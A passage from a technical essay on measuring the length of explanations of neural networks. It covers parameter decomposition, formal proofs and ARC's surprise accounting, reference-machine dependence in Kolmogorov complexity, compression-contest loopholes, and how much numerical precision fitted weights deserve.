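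Trying every combination is impossible, so they trained the decomposition against an optimiser that searches for the most damaging one. How well the result holds up depends on how long the search runs. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal.

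They don't think a decomposition should have to be completely robust. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit then adds a little noise, which normally mostly cancels. An unrestricted search could switch off only the circuits whose noise is negative, leaving the positive noise to add up. A decomposition that most people would call correct would then fail. They haven't settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

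The dictionary does affect training in one way, because frequently used subcomponents need more precise numbers. If a subcomponent is slightly wrong, the error recurs every time the model uses it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that rises slightly faster than frequency of use, to make the method more likely to split subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. They say they found this penalty largely by trial and error.

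They also used a bit count to group subcomponents from different matrices. With k groups, each use of a group costs log2 k + α × rank. Merging two equally common subcomponents shortens the total if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log2 k) / 2,

where c is the fraction of one's uses in which the model also uses the other. With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that coincide half the time should merge if α is below about 6.6, while two that coincide 90% of the time should merge if it is below about 60. They didn't tune α carefully, and mostly interpreted the subcomponents without grouping them.

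Bushnaq and colleagues argue that we want a short description of the computation, meaning all the steps that lead from the input to the output. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give short descriptions of activations. The researchers' own method gives short descriptions of the weights in use, which they call a proxy for short descriptions of the computation. Under this proxy, two rank-one subcomponents can count as equally simple even if the network's nonlinear parts do something trivial with one and something complicated with the other. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem.

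### Proofs about a network

A message can also support a claim about a network without reproducing its activations or weights. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, and wrote formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group that supported the work, discusses it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

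Here, the length of an explanation is the length of a proof about the network's accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. Another takes one line and establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that use the network's structure are shorter than the first and establish better bounds than the second. A checker doesn't have to trust the explainer's understanding, because a valid proof guarantees the bound.

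The explainer can still choose how tight a bound to aim for. Proof length and tightness have no common unit, so a checker can't judge whether a short proof of 80% accuracy is better than a longer proof of 90% unless someone decides how much extra length a given gain in tightness justifies.

ARC doubts that such proofs can ever cover large networks. A proof has to assume the worst about every way in which parts of the network might interact, including accidental interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question, and the bound gets looser with each assumption. Mathematicians, too, often cannot prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, though nearly everyone expects it.

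### Surprise accounting

ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that a network has no structure except what someone has pointed out. Their conclusions may change when someone points out more. To score them, ARC adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once you know about those coincidences.

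ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the results. The task is to explain why the circuit, which looks random, outputs TRUE on all 2^8 = 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the behaviour carries 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE then carries only log2(1/0.75) bits, or 106.25 bits over all 256 inputs.

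We next compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs of matching wires at the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have gone the other way, so the pattern takes 15 bits to describe. It makes matching wires tend to carry opposite values, though this tendency halves with each layer if we know nothing about the AND and OR gates. The correlation between the two inputs to the final gate is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%.

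So far the NOT gates have hardly helped. But wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven coincidences add 7 bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, which say how to negate an AND or an OR, the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR is too, and no surprise is left.

| Pattern pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
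| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23-bit explanation is a proof, unlike the two at about 107 bits. ARC allows that in some cases the best explanation may not be a proof. For example, if a circuit computed a cryptographic hash, we could probably do no better than treat its outputs as random.

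A total of 23 bits means a coincidence that would occur in about one random circuit in 8.4 million. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This would give explainers a rough idea of when to stop looking, which a valid description alone can't do. In this example, ARC already knew the answer because it had built the circuit by generating the top half at random and then copying and negating it.

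Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle but is meant to answer a different question. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, the principle favours a model that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. That model describes the behaviour very well but doesn't explain why this circuit, with all its gates, behaves that way. A checker who wants an explanation of the mechanism has to ask for one, because an explainer rewarded only for matching the outputs has no reason to include it.

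### What does a gate cost?

Counting 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND. More generally, the example assumes a reference class, which is a set of circuits that this one might have been. In this class, every two-input gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and every wire into such a gate is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not.

That choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the class had allowed six kinds of two-input gate, all equally likely, pointing out the final OR would count for log2 6, or about 2.6 bits, and so would each of the seven matches between gates in the two halves. The same explanation of the same circuit would then total about 36 bits. A checker can confirm every pattern in the explanation by looking at the circuit, but can't tell from the circuit how many bits each pattern should count for. The problem is worse for a trained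 network, because it's much less clear what else the network might have been.

The exact number of bits matters less in ARC's later work. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. The estimating program receives the network's weights and an explanation. The explanation can be about as long as the weights, and there is no reward for making it much shorter. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, so it doesn't need a requirement like independent additivity.

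A length limit that generous would let the explanation just state the average output. ARC therefore requires good answers, on average, to questions drawn at random from a family of questions about the network. When the family is large, the explanation is too short to list all the answers, so it has to contain something from which the program can work them out.

Compression still plays a part in ARC's thinking. In 2026 one ARC researcher wrote that the best current guess is to convey structure through certain types of compression. One candidate is an object's sophistication, roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks typical. Sophistication handles random noise better than Kolmogorov complexity. Noise has high Kolmogorov complexity because it takes many bits to reproduce, even though there's nothing in it to explain. But its sophistication is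 low, because a very short program can specify the set of all strings of the same length.

The researcher's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed describes it completely but would take a very long time to run. An explanation might therefore consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

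ARC is trying out its ideas on *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC still uses surprise accounting to judge whether it fully understands a model, but in practice it just measures how accurate its estimates are. The ARC researcher conceded in 2026 that, when it came to finding and using structure in a network, the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem.

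## How much can the choice of language change the length?

ARC's 23-bit explanation of a circuit grows to about 36 bits if the circuit could have contained six kinds of gate instead of two. Languages for describing whole networks leave far more room for choice, and an explainer who picks the language can make almost any description look short. When the reference code is a programming language, a theorem limits how much the choice matters, but for a single network that limit can be too loose to be useful.

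### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal computers, either of which could serve as the reference machine. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that makes U print x, and K_V(x) for the same length on V. The invariance theorem states that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where the constant c depends on U and V but not on x.

The proof uses a translator, a string t that makes U behave like V. If U reads t followed by any program p written for V, it prints whatever V would have printed from p alone. Such a t exists because a universal computer, by definition, can imitate any other computer once it has the right instructions. Now take the shortest program for x on V and put t in front of it. The result is a program that makes U print x, so

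K_U(x) ≤ length of t + K_V(x).

A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer translator. Ray Solomonoff published this argument in 1964, a year before Kolmogorov, and called t the "translation instructions". *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses LISP and Java as its example. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x.

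Since c stays the same as x gets more complex, its share of the total shrinks. Shaw and colleagues rely on this when they leave the reference machine out of their notation for transformers. But the theorem is of little use for exact values. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and add that a statement such as K(a) = b doesn't mean much. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) point out in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that on some universal machines every string has even complexity, and on others every string has odd complexity.

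Estimates vary widely for the length of a translator between two languages that people might actually use. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices of language would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. Leonid Levin hoped to reduce the difference to tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers.

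Whether 100,000 bits is a lot depends on what the explainer is describing:

| Description | Length in bits | 100,000 bits in comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2's weights, at 16 bits each | 112 billion | 0.00009% of the length |
| Dictionary of the GPT-2 SAE | 307 million | 0.03% of the length |
| That SAE's active entries for one token | 1,405 | 71 times the length |
| ARC's explanation of its circuit | 23 | about 4,300 times the length |

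The choice between two ordinary languages hardly affects the length of a network's weights, but the difference it makes can be larger than a small explanation itself. It can also change which of two explanations is shorter. If one explanation needs 300,000 bits in Python and another needs 330,000, the second could easily be shorter in a different language.

### A machine built for one network

These estimates assume that nobody designed the language with the answer in mind. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows what happens when somebody does. He starts with an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s made from a million coin flips. Almost certainly, U_nice has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. He then defines another machine, U_bad, with two rules:

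- If the input is 0, print s.
- If the input is 1 followed by a program p, run p on U_nice.

U_bad can compute everything U_nice can, using programs one bit longer, so it is also universal. But it can describe s in only one bit.

The same trick works for any finite object. If s is the weights of Llama 2, the whole network has a one-bit description. The invariance theorem still holds. A translator that lets U_bad run U_nice's programs takes one bit, but a translator in the other direction has to contain the weights, so c may be as large as 112 billion bits. The theorem guarantees a constant for each pair of machines, but not a single constant that works for every pair.

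*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses the theorem to show that the test for a random infinite sequence doesn't depend on the machine. A sequence passes if, for some constant c, its first N bits have complexity at least N − c for every N. A different machine may need a different c, but if a suitable c exists on one machine, one exists on all of them. A machine like U_bad can shorten the description of the beginning of a sequence, but not of everything after it. A network's weights are a single string of fixed length, so such a machine could shorten the description of the whole string.

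Most purpose-built languages are less blatant than U_bad. In code golf, programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task, and some use languages invented for the purpose, with one-character names for common operations. *jcram golf* points out that the built-in functions of such a language work like the fixed dictionary of a compressor. An explainer could likewise describe a network in a language whose standard library included the GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. This would save 307 million bits on any description that used the dictionary, and a checker who counted only the description would miss them. The count would be misleading even if the explainer was honest and had good reasons to want such a library.

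### Charging for the translator

A translator is a decoder that the explainer supplies, so its bits count like any other decoder's, and the checker doesn't have to judge whether a language is natural. Together, a translator t and a message p form a program for the reference machine U that prints x, so their total length is at least K_U(x), whatever language the explainer designs. An explainer who uses U_bad has to submit a translator containing a million coin flips, which brings the total to slightly more than a million bits. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Gregory Chaitin defines his machine so that the translator's bits are always counted, because every message begins with a LISP program that interprets the rest.

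A new language can still shorten the total even when its definition is counted. If a new notation takes 20,000 bits to define and saves 500 bits on each description, the total is shorter once there are more than 40 descriptions. The definition is counted only so that an explainer can't make a description look shorter by moving information into the notation.

Compression contests often use this rule. The programmer Matt Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, ranks programs by how small they make a billion bytes of Wikipedia, and includes the size of the decompression program. A student contest at the University of Helsinki shows why he does. Teams contributed some of the data themselves, and the University of Helsinki's *scoreboard final* lists how every team's compressor did on every file. These are some of the results, in bytes:

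| File | Original size | Team bucket | Team some_pokemon | Team group | Team monty_python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bucket.1.dat | 400 | 1 | 464 | 401 | 400 |
| bucket.2.dat | 3,200 | 1 | 3,264 | 3,201 | 3,200 |
| bucket.3.dat | 3,600 | 1 | 3,664 | 3,601 | 3,600 |
| group.boring_bytes.dat | 2,000 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 1 | 2,000 |
| monty_python_data_1.dat | 2,700 | 2,701 | 2,764 | 2,701 | 1 |
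| Decompressor | | 2,464 | 1,695 | 6,534 | 3,819 |

Each file takes one byte in its own team's language and its full length or more in every other team's. We need the last row to tell a real discovery from a copy of the file stored in the decompressor, and even then we can't always tell. The three bucket files total 7,200 bytes, and the bucket team's decompressor is only 2,464 bytes, so it can't contain copies of them all. The files must have a short description that the other teams missed, presumably because a small program generated them. The group team's decompressor is more than three times as long as boring_bytes.dat, so it may well contain the whole file.

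Another team's report, the University of Helsinki's *Project*, describes a task in which students had to encode whether each mushroom in a dataset was poisonous. The decompressor could read the mushroom's other properties. The students found a rule, based on odour, spore colour and a few other features, that classified every mushroom correctly. They wrote the rule into the decompressor, which reduced the compressed file to one byte. Later they noticed that moving the rule into the compressed file would reduce the combined size of the two by a few bytes. Because the contest counted both, they moved it, even though this made the compressed file larger.

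### Bits hidden in file names and file boundaries

Adding up the sizes of the decoder and the message isn't enough if the decoder can also get information from elsewhere. Mahoney made this point with BARF, a joke compressor he advertised as able to shrink any nonempty file by at least one byte, and so to reduce it to nothing after enough rounds.

BARF shrinks each of the 14 files in the Calgary corpus, long used as a benchmark by compression researchers, to one byte. The byte holds the file's number in the list, and the program contains the files. BARF therefore works like U_bad, but with 14 favoured strings instead of one. A checker who adds the program's size, about 1 MB, to the score gets about a million bytes instead of 14. That wasn't a good result even in 2003, when BARF came out, because a contest that counts the decompressor along with the data had already reached 653,720 bytes for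 the same files in November 2002.

For other files, BARF tries its ordinary method first. If that doesn't help, it uses one of 256 further methods, one for each possible value of the file's first byte. The method removes that byte, and BARF records which method it used by adding an extension to the file's name, from .x0a for a first byte of 0 to .x9v for 255.

No single method could do this, because there are so few shorter files that one decoder can reproduce at most about 0.4% of the files of a given length from them. BARF gets around this by using 256 decoders, but the recipient has to be told which one to run, and that takes 8 bits, exactly as many as BARF removed.

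Nelson (2009), in *The Million Random Digit Challenge*, describes his standing challenge to write a program that recreates a file of a million random digits and is smaller than the file, counting any data the program needs. In a demonstration, Mahoney removed three bytes from Nelson's file and renamed it random.bin.x1b.x5z.x2l. The extensions use 12 characters to encode the three missing bytes, 27, 155 and 63. Mahoney remarked that after 39,937 rounds, the file and a 39,936-byte decompressor would together be one byte smaller than the original. The file's name would by then be about 160,000 characters long.

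Patrick Craig used a similar idea to claim a cash prize. In 2001 Mike Goldman was offering $5,000 to anyone who could compress a random file, for an entry fee of $100. As Toohey recounts in *Coding challenge goes wrong* (2025), Craig asked whether he could send several compressed files instead of one, and Goldman agreed. Craig requested a file of 3,145,728 bytes, cut it into 219 pieces at places where a certain character occurred, and deleted that character at each cut. His 156-byte decompressor rejoined the pieces with the character in between.

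Joining 219 pieces takes 218 copies of the character, so Craig should have saved 218 bytes, or 62 after counting the decompressor. In his email to Goldman, he instead reported that the pieces totaled 3,145,528 bytes, which is 200 fewer than the original, and that the net saving was 44 bytes. By either count, the pieces and the decompressor together were smaller than the original file.

But the decompressor also needed to know where each piece ended. It got this from the file system, which stores the length of every file and which nobody had thought to count. The number of ways to choose 218 places out of 3,145,728 is the binomial coefficient C(3,145,728, 218), so stating one choice takes

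log2 C(3,145,728, 218) ≈ 3,321 bits,

or about 415 bytes. If we charge for those, Craig's entry is 353 bytes longer than the original file:

| Item | Change in bytes |
| --- | --- |
| Deleted characters | −218 |
| Decompressor | +156 |
| Positions of the cuts | +415 |
| Total | +353 |

A random file of this size contains about 12,000 copies of any given character, and part of the 415 bytes records which of them Craig chose. If he had agreed beforehand to cut at the first 218 copies, which would typically all fall within the first 56,000 bytes, the list would have taken about 257 bytes, still more than he deleted. No scheme of this kind shortens random data on average, because no code does.

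Goldman refused to pay. He complained that the end of a file doesn't take up less space than the character it replaced, and that Craig had only moved data to another part of the file system. Craig answered that the challenge was only about recreating a file from smaller ones, not about compression, but he eventually dropped his claim. Craig had followed the rules, but Goldman was right that the information had only been moved. A file boundary works like a comma between codewords, giving the explainer a third symbol that isn't counted in the length. If Goldman had insisted on a single file, Craig would have had to put the commas inside it.

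### Is there a natural reference machine?

If the checker counts translators and hidden channels toward the length, the only free choice left is the machine on which the translators run. Several people have tried to find a machine that everyone would have to accept.

One idea is to look for the smallest constants. Chaitin wrote his own version of LISP for this purpose and published explicit constants. One version of his book *The Limits of Mathematics* shows that any string of n bits has a program of at most 2n + 469 bits. In another version, which uses a new construction of the machine, the bound is 2n + 140. The 140 bits are a program of 20 characters at 7 bits each. The same change reduces the extra bits needed to describe two strings together from 140 to 56. So even one author using variants of one language changed these bounds by up to 329 bits.

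John Tromp went further and used combinatory logic, a spare notation with no variables. Bauwens and colleagues report that his universal program takes only 425 bits. He also designed binary lambda calculus, a language in which every program is built from functions. According to *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT*, he was responding to Chaitin's complaint that the lambda calculus is elegant but too slow to use. Tromp replied that only certain habits are slow, such as writing numbers in unary. His language also saves bits by replacing each variable name with a number that counts outwards to the function that introduced the variable.

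Nobody could hide a network in 425 bits. That small size is an advantage, but it depends on the language we use to measure the machine. Measured in its own language, U_bad is as simple as possible, because it needs no translator to imitate itself. Tromp's machine is also simple when measured in many other languages, and he designed it without any particular network in mind, which should satisfy most checkers. It would be inconvenient, however, because an explainer who wanted to multiply two matrices would first have to define multiplication. Bauwens and colleagues also note that nobody seems to have made much use of Levin's or Chaitin's machines since Levin and Chaitin proposed them.

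Müller looked for a definition of "natural" that doesn't start from any particular machine. He noticed that U_bad only has to read a 1 to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs the million bits of s to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are, in general, the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

To make this precise, Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, whatever handles the rest of the input is itself a machine. For example, if U_bad reads a 1, it becomes U_nice. He considered a random walk that moves between machines in this way but visits only universal ones. The walk would often go from U_bad to U_nice and almost never back. If it settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. We could then average over all machines and get a complexity that didn't depend on any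 one of them.

It doesn't settle. Müller built a sequence of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which the machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary machine U, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The chance of getting all zeros halves at each step, so the chance of never getting them is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that reaches M1 therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of moving along this sequence forever, so no stable distribution over all universal machines can exist. Müller found that some smaller collections of machines do have one. In his example, every machine in the collection resets to a machine U whenever a particular word appears in the input, but somebody has to choose both U and the word.

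He also gave a more general reason to expect failure. If we apply any computable rule that relabels the strings to the output of every machine, the relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the original ones did. Knowing which machines can imitate which therefore gives us no reason to prefer one set of labels. The same ambiguity arises in practice when we write out a network's weights, because we could go row by row or column by column, and neither order is the true one. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He proved this for his own method, and his argument that it holds for other methods is persuasive but not a proof.

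The choice of language does less damage than it might seem to if the checker counts the length of the program that translates between languages. A program that switches from rows to columns is only a few lines long, so it adds very little to the description length. A program that swaps Llama 2's weights with the string 0 has to contain the weights, so counting its length exposes the false compression. That length still depends on a reference machine, which people have to choose by agreement because there is no mathematical rule for choosing one.

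Chris Wallace, who helped invent the minimum message length principle, and David Dowe argued in 1999 that there was nothing to remove, because the choice of machine expresses what someone knows before seeing the data. A machine that prints s from a one-bit program in effect gives s a probability of at least one half. Choosing U_bad in advance would therefore mean claiming that this particular sequence of a million coin flips had at least an even chance of coming up, which nobody could believe without having seen the flips. This argument gives a reason to reject U_bad, which Müller's random walk couldn't do.

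Their view also explains why one careful checker would count Llama 2's weights while another, who already has them, would not. Bauwens and colleagues suggest, half seriously, that large language models might serve as shared prior knowledge, since they assign probabilities to text and have learned from a vast amount of it. But people would still have to agree on which model to use and what to train it on.

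Even a modest translator can change probabilities enormously. Adding 100 bits to a description divides the corresponding probability by 2^100, or about 10^30. This is why Levin wanted constants of only a few tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues give the example of testing whether a coin is fair. If a record of n flips has a description of n − d bits, the evidence against fairness is about as strong as a p-value of 2^(−d). With d = 50, that is less than one in 10^15, which would convince nearly anyone. But another reasonable language might need 50 more bits, and then there would be no evidence against fairness. They see no practical hope of using such a measure as a standard of proof in court.

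### A recent theorem about explanations

The same constant appears in a theorem on explaining AI systems. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that if an AI performs a complex task well, its explanation can't be both completely faithful and short enough to understand. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful.

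By a completely faithful explanation they mean a text from which a fixed program, the interpretation function, can compute the AI's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives answer y to question x, let E be the length of the explanation in bits, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. Then

−log2 Q(y | x) + E + 2 log2(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

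The inequality follows from a two-part code. Someone who has the explanation can work out the AI's probabilities, then decode the answer from about −log2 Q(y | x) further bits. The explanation and those bits together describe the answer, so they can't be much shorter than the answer's shortest description. The inequality's extra logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. If the right answers are complex and the AI predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

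The constant c accounts for everything the decoder needs besides the message, including the interpretation function, so it will usually be negative. It depends on the reference machine and the interpretation function but is the same for every AI, question and answer. The theorem establishes only that such a constant exists, but its value matters a good deal here because C(y | x) is the complexity of a single answer. An answer of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits before compression, and its complexity can hardly be more than that. If the decoder and interpretation function take 50,000 bits on the reference machine, which is within the range that Bauwens and colleagues consider realistic, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality holds even for an empty explanation. The inequality constrains explanations only when the answers are much longer.

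An explainer could also write an interpretation function that contains the AI's weights, which would make a one-character explanation completely faithful. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because c would drop by roughly the length of the weights, which is up to 112 billion bits for Llama 2. Suzuki and Wang fix the interpretation function before considering any AI, so a function built around one network wouldn't shorten the explanations of unrelated ones. But a checker who has only one network to consider can't rely on this, and has to count the interpretation function as part of the explanation.

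## How much does numerical precision change the count?

Explanations of neural networks consist mostly of numbers. A typical real number has infinitely many binary digits and no rule that generates them, so whoever writes the explanation has to round it and choose how many digits to keep. Each binary digit they keep adds one bit to the count.

A checker who counted numbers instead of bits would be easy to fool. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store an entire corpus in a single weight. A weight with 8 billion binary digits could hold a 1 GB text, and its value could be tiny. Counting bits prevents this, but the explainer still chooses the precision.

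### How many digits does a fitted number deserve?

Take the 1,000 coin flips with 100 heads again. The explainer has to state the coin's probability of heads, θ, by naming a point on a grid of evenly spaced values. A finer grid takes more bits to name but leaves a smaller rounding error. If the error is e, the flips take about

n e² / (2 ln 2 × θ(1 − θ))

more bits than they would with the best-fitting θ. On a grid with spacing δ, the average of e² is δ²/12, and naming a point takes log2(1/δ) bits. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

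δ = √(12 θ(1 − θ) / n),

so the number of bits to spend on θ is

log2(1/δ) = ½ log2 n − ½ log2(12 θ(1 − θ)).

The last term doesn't grow with n, which leaves Jorma Rissanen's rule that a parameter fitted to n observations deserves about ½ log2 n bits. For 1,000 flips that is about 5 bits, while a standard floating-point number takes 32:

| Bits for θ | Average extra bits for the flips | Total above 469 |
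| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 32.0 |

The menu of nine coins needed only 3.2 bits, but that was luck, because the menu happened to include a 10% coin.

*The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* explains the rule using the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Another 1,000 flips of the same coin could easily give 90 heads or 110, so the third decimal place of θ mostly reflects chance. Four times as many flips would halve the standard error and justify one more bit of precision.

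For k parameters, the rule gives (k/2) log2 n bits. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* summarises two theorems that Rissanen proved in 1984. Under suitable conditions, a two-part code needs only about that many more bits than a code built on the true distribution, and no prefix code does better on average except for rare parameter values. The decoder also needs the precision, so *Unified model selection approach based on minimum description length principle* (2019) counts the bits needed to state d, the number of digits per parameter, as well as the kd bits for the digits.

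For language models, the rule gives implausible answers. By this rule, a network trained on a trillion tokens would need about 20 bits per weight. But in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compress text very well using Llama 3.1 with weights rounded to 4 bits and Mistral 7B with weights rounded to 3. The rule assumes that the data determine every parameter, but they leave much of a large network undetermined.

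### Noisy weights and bits back

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) calls it "a terrible waste of bits" to give every weight the same precision, because some weights can change a lot without much effect on the predictions. The paper therefore gives each weight a bell curve instead of a single value. A wide curve means almost any value in a broad range works.

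It seems that sending a curve should take more bits than sending a number. Hinton and van Camp avoid this with an argument called bits-back coding, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Chris Wallace in 1990. It works like this:

1. The explainer uses a supply of random bits to pick an exact value for each weight from its curve.
2. The explainer sends those values, in a code based on a bell curve that both parties agreed on beforehand, and then sends the corrections that turn the network's predictions into the training outputs.
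3. The recipient, who already has the inputs, reconstructs the outputs, runs the same learning algorithm and arrives at the same curves.
4. From the curves and the chosen values, the recipient works out which random bits the explainer used.

The recipient therefore gets the random bits too, so Hinton and van Camp subtract their number from the message's length. If the explainer had used a compressed file in place of the random bits, the recipient would now have that file.

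Suppose the agreed curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one weight's own curve has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/8. Sending a value to a tolerance of 2^(−20) takes about 22 bits on average, and the recipient gets about 19 of them back, so the weight uses about 3 bits net. At a tolerance of 2^(−30), the figures are 32 and 29, and the difference is still 3, so the choice of tolerance doesn't affect the count. Doubling the width of the weight's curve saves about one bit, but it makes the predictions noisier, so the corrections take more bits. Training can then find the width for each weight that minimizes the total number of bits.

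*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) notes that bits-back coding saves bits when the sender transmits both the weights and the training outputs, but that nobody knows whether the same saving is available for the weights alone. We therefore can't simply subtract the saving from the length of a description that covers only the weights. The recipient also has to repeat the training. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) calls the scheme optimal but often impractical, and recommends rounding each weight to a limited number of bits instead.

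Hinton and van Camp tested their method by training a network with 521 weights on only 105 examples to predict how effective certain peptide molecules are. The network's squared error on new molecules was 28.6% of the error from always guessing the average. The figure was 31.7% with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and 96.7% with no penalty on the weights.

But the shortest description they found was of a different network, whose weights were all equal except one and which predicted no better than guessing the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing weights. To avoid it, they counted only 5% of the weights' description length at the start of training and gradually raised the share to 100%. They also didn't count the bits needed to state the agreed curve, a mixture of five curves that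 they adjusted during training.

Another approach is to send no weights, which leaves no precision to choose. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prequential code, in which the explainer sends the training labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the blocks before it, much as some compressors do with the Wikipedia extract. However, both parties must get exactly the same network after each block.

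### Precision when the loss is flat

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends Rissanen's rule to neural networks. It uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions.

They ask how much of the space of possible weights is good enough. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Naming a region of that size takes about log2(total volume / V(ε)) bits, just as a wide interval gets a short codeword. When ε is small, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so the number of bits is about

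λ log2(1/ε).

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and it is smaller when the loss is flatter. Here is what happens with a single weight w between −1 and 1, if the loss may rise by one millionth:

| Rise in loss | Acceptable values of w | λ | Bits for w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | −0.001 to 0.001 | 1/2 | 10 |
| w⁴ | −0.032 to 0.032 | 1/4 | 5 |
| none | all | 0 | 0 |

With n observations, the best tolerance is about 1/n, for the same reason as with the coin. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of a code built on the true distribution by

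λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded. The multiplicity m is another number that depends on the shape of the loss. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives Rissanen's rule again. In a neural network λ can be much smaller than d/2, so the average weight deserves only (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. It also assumes that the two parties share a grid of distributions covering everything the model can represent. Building such a grid for a language model would be infeasible.

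Urdshals and colleagues therefore tested the idea with ordinary rounding on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They took snapshots of each model at different points in training, rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. Separately, they estimated λ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose.

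Snapshots with larger estimates of λ needed more values. Over a wide range of snapshots, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98 or more (1 is a perfect fit). Other tolerances gave similar curves. Simplifying the weight matrices instead of rounding gave less tidy results, and for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave curves that were too jagged to compare with λ.

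I would not read too much into the 0.98.

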